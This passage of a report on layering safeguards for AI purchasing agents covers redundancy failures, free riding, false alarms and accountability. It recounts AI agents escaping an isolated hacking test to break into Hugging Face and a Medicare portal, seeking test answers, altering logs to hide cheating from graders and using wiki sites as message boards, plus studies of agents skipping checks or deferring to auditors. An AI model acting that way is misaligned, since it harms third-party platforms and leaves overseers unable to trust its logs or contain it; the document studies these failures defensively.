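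Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, and they shared most of these conditions. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if its good behaviour didn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own.

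Their comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on judgement rather than measurement. It still suggests caution when a platform and an operator buy models from different companies that probably used similar training. The two models might misbehave under the same conditions, even if they make different mistakes in everyday tests.

### Testing two AI checks together

Suppose a purchasing service checks its agents' glove orders with an AI judge, and the marketplace checks them again with another judge that may run on the same model. The companies can test the pair as follows:

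1. Agree on the harms to test and on what counts as stopping an order. If nobody has measured how reviewers respond, report the results with reviews counted both ways.
2. List what the judges share, including the base model, instructions, tools and sources of information. Each company can tell an outside tester in confidence if it doesn't want to tell the other.
3. Collect harmful and ordinary orders from both companies and from outsiders, and have people label them. Remove any notes that give away the answer. Yang found telling words in the descriptions of 126 of the 560 harmful actions and hid the descriptions from the judges.
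4. Include enough harmful orders. If the judges have no joint misses on 300 of them, the true joint miss rate could still be about 1%.
5. Run both judges on every order, without showing either one the other's answer. In normal use the marketplace never receives the orders that the purchasing service blocks, so ordinary logs can't supply this comparison. Give each judge only the information it would normally have.
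6. Calculate the separate and joint miss rates for each type of harm. A judge that doesn't have the clinic's request adds nothing against orders for the wrong item, however well it does overall.
7. Compare how often the marketplace's judge misses the agents' own mistakes and similar mistakes that people have planted. Ghanem suggests dividing the first rate by the second. If it misses 30% of the agents' mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, a sign that the judge shares the agents' blind spots.
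8. Replace one judge with another company's model, then with fixed rules, and repeat the test on the same orders.
9. Let testers who know how both checks work attack the assembled system. Run the attack several times, and also run it with the checks switched off.
10. Record which model version answers each request, and repeat the tests after any change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, usually without any other sign of the change.

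Suppose the service's own judge misses 100 of 1,000 harmful orders, and replacing the marketplace's check gives these invented results:

| Marketplace's check | Harmful orders it misses alone | Harmful orders both miss | Equivalent layers | Extra good orders blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the service's | 120 | 60 | 1.3 | 25 |
| Another company's model | 120 | 50 | 1.4 | 25 |
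| Fixed rules | 200 | 25 | 1.9 | 5 |

Although the fixed rules are the least accurate check on their own, they are the most useful one to add. Their advantage is even larger in ordinary use, when most orders are good. If 1% of 100,000 orders are harmful, adding a marketplace judge that uses the same model stops 40 more harmful orders but blocks 2,475 more good ones. Adding the fixed rules stops 75 more harmful orders and blocks 495 more good ones. The marketplace should therefore use the rules for these harms, provided they still work when the testers attack them, and keep an AI judge for harms that rules can't describe, such as misleading listings.

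## How extra safeguards can weaken a system

A new check can make a system less safe even if it works as designed and catches harm that the other checks miss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra protection can backfire in three ways: the new part can make the others fail, people can do less because they expect someone else to act, and people can take more risks because they feel protected.

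### A safeguard that causes the accident

An extra jet engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that can explode and destroy the rest. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's article at length, including his assumption that 40% of engine failures take the other engines with them. Suppose that a plane can fly on one engine, and that each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, which is far higher than the real figure. With n engines, the chance of losing all power is

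1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ + 0.006ⁿ

This comes to 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. Sagan says Boeing used a similar analysis to choose two engines for the 777.

The damage can also spread to a different system. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still provided enough thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems and left the plane uncontrollable.

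Software guards can cause new faults too. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns rules from a coding agent's past misbehaviour. In 300 test runs, it prevented abnormal actions in 129 and introduced new ones in seven. The guard was still worthwhile overall, but a company that counted only the prevented actions would overstate its benefit.

### Guards who rely on each other

Guards, unlike engines, can relax when they know they have backup. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers in Sagan's example. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard's effectiveness is e and their failures are otherwise independent, n guards stop an attack with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

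Bunn also tried gentler assumptions, in which each added guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The results are very different:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

There was no public data on which column is closest to the truth. Bunn found the multiplying versions more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards. Guards can also improve each other's work. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force could also apply a two-person rule, so that no guard could betray the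 site alone.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Hiring more guards made security worse when it let in more infiltrators than managers could control. Guards who slacked off offset some of the new hiring and made the infiltration problem worse. Extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire by itself, but it left a smaller safety margin against infiltrators.

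### Who makes the effort

Platforms and operators can also leave work to each other because it saves them money. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this choice. Party i spends cᵢ on each unit of effort xᵢ and receives vᵢ if the system works, so its expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

P is the probability that the system works, and F combines the parties' efforts. F can be the sum of those efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot).

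Suppose a wrong glove order costs the clinic's operator $100 and the marketplace $10. Each unit of effort costs either of them $1, and the chance of failure is e^(−F). A party acting alone stops when another unit costs more than it saves. The operator would therefore reduce the chance of failure to 1%, and the marketplace would reduce it to 10%.

| Safety depends on | Who makes the effort | Chance of failure | Best for both together |
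|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Operator only | 1% | 0.9% |
| Weakest party | Both, at the marketplace's level | 10% | 1.8% |
| Best party | Operator only | 1% | 0.9% |

When reliability depends on the companies' combined effort, the marketplace does nothing, because the operator already does more than the marketplace would have done alone. Two companies can therefore both be responsible for a check and get no more protection than one would provide. Varian also shows that the company doing the work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. If one company commits first, it may choose to do nothing and leave the work to the other, and reliability then stays the same or falls.

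When safety depends on whichever party does the least, the operator has no reason to do more than the marketplace. Adding parties with different costs reduces safety, because the party with the highest cost relative to its benefit determines how safe the system is.

The three recurring settings each resemble a different case, at least for some of their main risks:

- **Marketplace: sum of efforts.** Clearer listings and more careful comparison by the agent both reduce the number of wrong orders.
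- **Tool gateway: weakest party.** If the gateway, the operator and a software supplier can all read an agent's password, an attacker needs only the most careless of them.
- **Signal controller: best party.** A working conflict monitor can prevent a collision between two streams of traffic, and so can cars that brake in time.

Which case applies depends on the property as well as the setting. A spending limit at a gateway is closer to the best-party case, because the tightest limit stops the order. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game, which fits attackers who look for the least protected agent on a marketplace.

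If safety depends on the companies' combined effort, the contract should state how much each must do. If it depends on the weakest party, the contract should set a minimum standard for everyone. If one good safeguard is enough, the contract should name its owner and require proof that it works.

### Whether AI agents check less

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models would pay for checks that mostly help others. An agent could keep a reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a cost k to discover a hazard facing another agent. In the controlled version, checking guaranteed a team success of which the agent received a share α. It therefore gained from checking only if

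α > 0.35 + k

Checking helped the team even when the agent that checked lost more than it gained. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked just below its break-even point, checked 69% of the time at that point, and always checked just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where checking left it worse off, and Fable 5 did so in 98%.

Fable 5 gave the clearest null result, but that result did not hold in the full game, where the other agent also made its own choices. In that game, Fable 5's checking rate fell from 56% when checks were free to 6% when they cost 0.15. The experiments also gave the models explicit payoffs, so a model that skipped an unprofitable check may just have been following its assigned goal.

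*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks. In one, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the test data made it impossible to do both. Either a single agent did the job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

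With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and between 12 and 17 points with the other models.

The teams tested the complete sepsis program less often and were less likely to fix harm they discovered. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task but explained the news results less well. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it. A platform and an operator could similarly name one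 person to test an order's whole route and give that person the authority to get faults fixed on both sides.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports a different experiment, which placed models beside simulated auditors. When two auditors endorsed a wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one benchmark and from 98% to 9% on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect. In one condition, 68% of the reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were correct. The models had often reasoned correctly and then deferred to the auditors, so the results are partly evidence of conformity rather than reduced effort.

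None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling an agent that another layer will check its work. A direct test would give the same agent the same orders, mention the marketplace's check in half the runs, and count how often the agent compares each order with the request. Until someone runs this test, operators have little reason to tell agents about later checks. In Vaid's experiments, adding a sentence that explained which code the system would accept made cheating much more common.

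### Whether people take more risks

Sagan's main example of people taking more risks is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Hot gas escaped through a booster joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The night before the launch, four managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on rules that gradually made the risk seem normal.

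Rollbacks could have a similar effect on AI agents. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often instead of asking the user. It proposes lowering an agent's reputation score whenever someone has to reverse its action. The paper reports no experiment. Its proposal might also lead users to hide mistakes if reporting one restricts their agent.

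Survey evidence from programmers is mixed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. The share was nearly as high among developers who carefully reviewed the agents' code (61%) as among the others (67%).

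Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. However, in their survey, Wu and colleagues found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. If safeguards made people bolder, developers with more safeguards should probably have granted more autonomy. The survey can't establish whether safeguards have this effect, because it relies on self-reports and didn't change anyone's safeguards.

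Some people check work more carefully when AI is involved. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described checking AI-written code changes more deeply, such as by running the code themselves, because the code can look clean and still be wrong.

### False alarms add up

Each safeguard also blocks some good actions. If five checks each wrongly stop 3% of good actions and their mistakes are independent, together they stop

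1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1%

The total would be only 3% if all the checks stopped the same actions. Checks that make different mistakes catch more harmful actions together, but they also stop more harmless ones because their false alarms overlap less.

The effect is larger for tasks with several steps. If a task requires ten actions and any block ends it, 74% of good tasks finish with one check and only 22% with five.

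Suppose 10,000 orders include 100 bad ones, and each check independently catches half of the bad orders that reach it. As in the earlier outage example, blocking a good order costs $3. A bad order costs $20 if the clinic can cancel it and $2,000 if it triggers an irreversible payment.

| Check added | Extra bad orders stopped | Extra good orders blocked | Net benefit, cancellable orders | Net benefit, irreversible payments |
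|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 297 | $109 | $99,109 |
| Second | 25 | 288 | −$364 | $49,136 |
| Third | 12.5 | 279 | −$588 | $24,162 |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 271 | −$688 | $11,687 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 263 | −$726 | $5,461 |

The marketplace should therefore use one check for cancellable glove orders, while even a fifth is worthwhile for irreversible payments.

False-alarm rates in practice can be much higher than 3%. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested safety instructions for agents that use third-party "skills", which are add-ons for particular tasks. When agents could choose whether to read the instructions, they rejected 1.9% of harmless skills. Loading the instructions every time gave much better protection, but agents rejected 22.5% of harmless skills.

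Some guards add little safety. In *OSGuard* (2026), an agent operating a computer completed 62.2% of tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding the guardrail that had scored best on individual actions reduced unsafe completions modestly and did not increase safe ones.

Sending every blocked order to a person would not solve the problem. The five checks above would block about 1,500 of the 10,000 orders, and reviewing those at a minute each would take 25 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and shows that an attacker can exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests. A platform should decide how many cases its reviewers can handle well, then set its checks to block no more than that.

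### When people switch checks off

Suppose operators who place a tenth of all orders get tired of the false alarms and switch off all five checks. Of the 100 bad orders, about ten now pass unchecked and about three more get past the checks that are still on. Three checks that everyone left on would do slightly better, letting through 12.5 bad orders and blocking far fewer good ones.

Operators can also avoid a gateway's checks by sending their agents through ordinary web pages, the route most of the shopping agents in Forter's count took. If a gateway blocks too many good orders, it may end up protecting only the customers patient enough to keep using it. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) adds this kind of problem to Sagan's list: security measures can fail because they ignore how people work.

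A check that users can switch off shouldn't be the primary safeguard against serious harm. For less serious risks, an override should cover one order or a short period, and the system should record who approved it. If the marketplace relies on the operator's check, the operator's software should notify the marketplace when that check is off. Otherwise, the marketplace would keep relying on a check that isn't running. Once notified, it could lower the operator's spending limit until the check is back on.

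### The gateway as a single point of failure

A gateway often stores the passwords or access tokens that agents use to reach shops, databases and payment services. This keeps these credentials away from agents that an attacker might manipulate, but also puts many credentials in one place.

Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 2% chance per year of leaking their agent's credentials. Attackers then obtain the credentials of 20 agents a year on average. If a better-protected gateway holds all the credentials and has a 0.5% chance per year of a leak, the average falls to five agents a year, but every leak exposes all 1,000.

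The average can understate the danger. An attacker with a thousand stolen identities could place enough fraudulent orders in an hour to use up every supplier's capacity. Attackers will also put more effort into breaching a gateway that holds so many credentials. An AI check at the gateway gives them another way in if it reads messages from outsiders and has access to those credentials.

A gateway can also make outages more common. If the gateway and the shop behind it each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time. An agent that needs both then loses about 17.5 hours a year, instead of the 8.8 it would lose with the shop alone. A second gateway would make outages much rarer, but like an extra engine that might explode, it adds a risk of its own: if it holds copies of all the credentials, thieves have another place to steal them.

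A platform can reduce this risk without giving up the gateway:

- Separate the AI that reads requests from the software that holds credentials.
- Issue credentials that expire quickly and work for only one shop and a limited amount.
- Encrypt each operator's credentials with a different key, and keep those keys outside the gateway.
- Let operators cancel credentials directly with the shop or payment service, in case the gateway is down or an attacker controls it.
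- Divide operators among several gateways that do not share credentials, so that one theft exposes only some of them.

### When redundancy makes a system safer

The best reply to Sagan comes from aviation and nuclear power. An airliner can normally land safely after losing an engine, and nuclear plants have backup pumps and power supplies for cooling the reactor. Removing these backups would make both industries more dangerous, even though a backup can sometimes cause an accident. Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and used experience with airliner engines to distinguish between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a shared outside cause.

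That distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. Barriers between parts, such as a separate encryption key for each operator, can keep a failure from spreading. When one outside cause could affect several parts, those parts need to respond differently to it. An example is using fixed rules beside an AI judge, which overlapped less in Yang's measurements than two AI judges did.

Brooker (2019), an engineer who builds large computer systems, gives four conditions under which redundancy improves availability. The added complexity must not cause more downtime than the redundancy prevents. The system must be able to run with some parts missing, detect which parts are healthy, and return to full redundancy.

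Testing a backup gateway means checking whether it can carry the full load, whether the system detects when the main gateway gives wrong answers as well as when it stops responding, and whether agents return to the main gateway after a repair. People's work around a safeguard needs the same checks. Someone must notice when reviewers are approving everything, and someone must restore the original limit after an emergency, which Citigroup failed to do with its price control.

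## Finding out whose agent did it and who must respond

Suppose a clinic receives ten cartons of latex gloves that it says it never ordered. The marketplace has an order from an agent that used the clinic's account. The agent's operator has the clinic manager's instruction and a log of what the agent did. The agent may have misread the instruction, a thief may have used the clinic's credentials, or the marketplace may have recorded the wrong product. To find out what happened, the companies need to know whose agent it was, what the clinic had authorised, and which entries in their two logs describe the same order. They must start keeping these records before anything goes wrong.

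### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. A supervising agent can't explain a failure or put it right, so the chain of identities has to continue until it reaches someone who can. On a marketplace, that should be a legal person (a human being or a company).

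Agents can also start other agents. IMDA recommends limiting the scope and duration of an agent's authority, preventing the agent from transferring it, and not allowing anyone to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. The organisation should record each delegation. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that create other agents or serve several people with different permissions.

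If a purchasing service's 50 agents all share one password, the marketplace can use its log to trace an action to the service, but not to a particular agent. The service may still be able to find the agent responsible, but the marketplace can't suspend that agent without suspending the other 49.

For each order, the marketplace can store a number instead of the name of the nurse or manager behind it. Only the operator can connect that number to a person, and a contract should require it to do so after an incident. The marketplace also needs the operator's verified name and a contact who answers, because an operator that has disappeared can't identify anyone.

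### Signed payment mandates

An identity shows who sent an order, but not whether the user wanted it. A signed mandate records what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, implements such mandates with digital signatures. The user's device signs a document with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one character of the document makes the check fail.

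In the original version of the protocol, the procedure depends on whether the user is there to approve the purchase:

1. If the user is present, the shop signs a description of the basket, including the items and the price. The user then signs the same description. This cart mandate shows that both sides agreed to those terms.
2. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It sets conditions for the agent, such as the type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date.
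3. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and the card issuer that an agent is involved, and whether the user was present.

Suppose the manager signs an intent mandate for nitrile gloves, up to $500, valid until Friday. If the agent orders latex gloves from a listing that clearly says "latex", the mandate and the order together suggest that the operator's side was at fault. If the listing says "nitrile", they suggest that the seller or the marketplace was. If the mandate says only "gloves", it is much weaker evidence of who was at fault. The manager may have told the agent about the nurse's allergy, but the proof of that is in the operator's log.

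A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the manager read the document or that nobody else had the manager's phone. The card issuer could check the $500 ceiling without showing it to the seller, to keep the seller from exploiting it. A payment mandate doesn't cover what an agent may do with patients' records, so other kinds of action would need their own proof of authority.

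### Logs that investigators can match

Suppose the marketplace receives 3,000 requests a minute, and its clock may differ from the operator's by up to 30 seconds either way. An investigator who knows only when the agent sent its order would have to search about 3,000 requests, but could identify the right one if both companies had stored the same reference number for it.

| | Operator's log | Platform's log |
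|---|---|---|
| Who acted | User, agent and model version | Account, operator and credential used |
| Authority | The instruction and any approval | The mandate or limit it checked |
| Action | The request as the agent sent it | The request as it arrived |
| Checks | Which checks ran, and their results | The rule applied and the decision |
| Link | Reference number and time | The same reference number and its own time |

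If the request that arrived differs from the one the agent sent, something changed it on the way. If the platform received a request that the operator has no record of, someone may have stolen the credentials.

*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds three items to the list of things to log: messages between agents, human interventions and attempts to exceed limits. Much of this is private, so the marketplace can store a fingerprint of the manager's instruction, like a file checksum, while the operator keeps the text itself. If the operator later produces an altered instruction, the fingerprint won't match.

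### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment it intended to keep isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out and went looking for answers to the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

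| Date | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided not to stop it | – |
| 5 July | Found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and shut that service down | – |
| 7 July | Resumed the tests | – |
| 11–13 July | Didn't recognise the attack | The intrusion took place |
| 16 July | – | Disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
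| 17 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | – |
| 19 July | Received an alert about activity inside its own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made contact | Confirmed that the evidence matched its own |
| 21 July | Announced that its models were involved | – |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and correctly concludes that an autonomous agent system was behind them. But the company could not tell which model the agents ran on. The agents had also used other people's login credentials, so the account names in a log could identify the wrong people.

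The link between the two investigations emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. A server name is weak evidence by itself, since it could belong to a customer's project or an impostor, but together the matches made the link convincing within a day.

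OpenAI had the earliest chances to notice. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, which may be why staff let it continue on 27 June. On 5 July they found a serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn how significant the agents' communication with each other was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It designed that monitoring knowing what had happened, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than catching a new incident would be.

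Even the alert of 19 July concerned a later series of actions against OpenAI's own systems rather than the attack on Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked many of the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the analysis with an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face less restricted access to its models. A platform would do well to arrange such access before an incident.

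The agents had also used an application that a customer of a third company, Modal, was running on Modal's cloud hosting service. Modal said its platform and the isolation between customers were intact. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face agreed in its updated account and said the customer had not secured a public endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests. Modal was therefore responsible for keeping customers apart, and the customer for deciding who could use the application. Modal would still be well placed to pass on a warning, because it knows who its customers are. OpenAI said its agents had entered four accounts on four services, and that it would notify the services' owners directly.

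OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls, covering prevention, detection and the limiting of damage. It now puts two layers of network isolation around its riskiest tests. One incident can't show how independent the new controls are, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the repair as sound. But the conclusion fits Yang's measurements, in which safeguards of different kinds missed fewer of the same cases. Logs also need to be independent of the agents they record. OpenAI found that the models involved had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, which supports the cyber agencies' advice to keep logs out of an agent's reach.

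### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It took much longer to report an earlier incident. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs the service. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

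| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the platform | 20 July | 10 September |

OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident internally about eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. Better monitoring could shorten that delay. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia. Monitoring can't shorten this second delay, because somebody at OpenAI already knew about the incident. Shortening it requires a deadline and a named person who must meet it.

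The email went to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's security team saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but it was mostly not responsible for the delays within government that followed.

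Both organisations might have noticed the breach in June, since OpenAI had records of what its agent did and Services Australia ran the server the agent broke into. Once OpenAI knew, it had the clearest duty to tell Services Australia, which couldn't protect itself from something it hadn't seen. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate, and said that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately.

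Whether OpenAI also broke a law is a separate question. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the Australian government set up a taskforce that will consider whether anyone committed a criminal offence. White also quotes Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, who thinks AI companies asking for new rules have tended to disregard the ones that already apply to them.

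On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary scheme for disclosing when its models misbehave and includes six reports. OpenAI also has a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). This is an improvement, but because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI can choose when to release news that will embarrass it. Eleven days before publishing the framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were using wiki sites as message boards, after Reuters had reported on a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

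### The problem of many hands

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described a difficulty that both incidents share in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people build and run a computer system, each may contribute only a small part of a failure. Each can then blame someone else, often honestly, and nobody answers for the result. She called this "the problem of many hands", a phrase from political theory. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included software errors, the removal of hardware safety interlocks and the manufacturer's slow response to early reports.

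Several people can each be fully answerable for what they did in such cases, and Nissenbaum didn't conclude that nobody was to blame. The practical difficulty is making sure each of them knows this beforehand. In late June and early July, OpenAI's responders each dealt with their own immediate problem, and the people who might have recognised the pattern didn't have all the evidence for it.

### One accountable party for each component

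CoSAI's answer is to divide an AI system into components and name exactly one accountable party for each. Its example is a customer service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable:

- The model's developer, for how easily such tricks work on the model and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider, for the isolation that limits how far the damage can spread.
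- The application's developer, for filtering inputs and restricting which data the chatbot can reach.
- The company using the chatbot, for classifying its data, choosing which data the chatbot may access, and having an incident plan.

The investigators can then ask which of these controls failed and who must repair it, instead of looking for one culprit.

Under Singapore's framework, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January as guidance, and IMDA revised it in May. The deploying organisation assigns duties to its own teams and uses contracts to set out what outside suppliers owe it. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy PwC Singapore uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. The project owner is accountable for the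 agents' responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, engineers build and monitor the system, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. If a supplier's agents lack separate identities or good logs, IMDA suggests finding another supplier or giving the agents a narrower job.

The two schemes work well together. Singapore's makes one organisation answer for the whole agent, while CoSAI's is better for finding controls that nobody is responsible for. But both are mainly written for companies building or using an AI system. CoSAI lists eight roles, and Hugging Face had none of them for the agents that attacked it. A marketplace can put duties in its terms for agents that sign up, but only the law, or a wider agreement among AI companies, can impose duties towards a platform that never agreed to deal with the agent.

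Naming one accountable party is compatible with defence in depth, as long as each party is accountable for a control. In the glove market, the purchasing service is accountable for its $20,000 daily limit and the marketplace for its $200,000 one. Both limits reduce the damage from a runaway agent. If neither works, the service must explain why the first failed and the marketplace why the second did. Neither can use the other's limit as an excuse. One of them, here the purchasing service, should also coordinate the response, because otherwise each company could repair its own limit without checking whether the two still work together.

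At its two highest levels of autonomy, CoSAI departs from its own rule and gives the company that supplies the agent software and the developer of the application "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. That brings back the problem of many hands where it could do the most harm. Behaviour is too broad to treat as one component, but the companies can divide it. For example, the supplier could own the emergency stop, and the developer could own the list of tools the agent may use. CoSAI says that clear accountability eliminates finger-pointing during incidents, but it supports this with examples rather than measurements.

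### Blaming the nearest person

A rule that somebody must be accountable can lead to the wrong person being blamed. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on human error, although automated systems had given the people at the controls confusing information.

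The manager who approves a clinic's orders could easily be blamed unfairly for a bad one. Suppose 120 requests arrive in a day and the manager has ten minutes for them, or five seconds each. One request is for latex gloves, on the fourth line of a long description. The manager's approval will be on record, but a person can't reliably catch that detail in five seconds, and whoever designed the approval process should answer for the mistake.

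IMDA advises that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that the organisation should monitor how quickly people respond and how often they overrule the agent. If the manager approves all 120 requests in ten minutes, the company should treat that as a warning about the process. Before naming a person as the owner of a control, the company should confirm that this person gets the relevant information, has time to use it and has the authority to stop the action, because someone who lacks any of these can be blamed for a failure but can't do the owner's job.

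### A responsibility record

A platform and its operators can write down the result in a short record for each control. This one is for the purchasing service's daily limit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Agents order far more gloves than the clinics need |
| Control | Software stops all orders when the day's total reaches $20,000 |
| Accountable owner | The purchasing service, through its head of operations or a named deputy |
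| What the owner can see and stop | Every order from the service's 50 agents, before it leaves |
| Overlapping control | Limit of $200,000 a day, owned by the marketplace |
| Evidence that it works | Monthly test with a fake $50,000 order, and a log of blocked orders |
| Whom to tell if it fails | The marketplace's duty officer and the affected clinics |
| Who coordinates the response | The purchasing service |
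| Who approves a restart | The head of operations and someone outside the team that runs the agents |
| Next review | After any change to the model or software, and at least every three months |

The owner entry should name a job as well as a company, so that people know whom to contact. The "see and stop" entry guards against moral crumple zones. If nobody can fill it in truthfully, the control needs a different owner or a different design.

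### An incident-notice procedure

The companies also need to agree on how to warn each other. The time limits below are suggestions for a marketplace, and a service that controls traffic would need much shorter ones.

1. **Pause the agent and save the evidence.** OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Copy the logs before anyone restarts or rebuilds a system.
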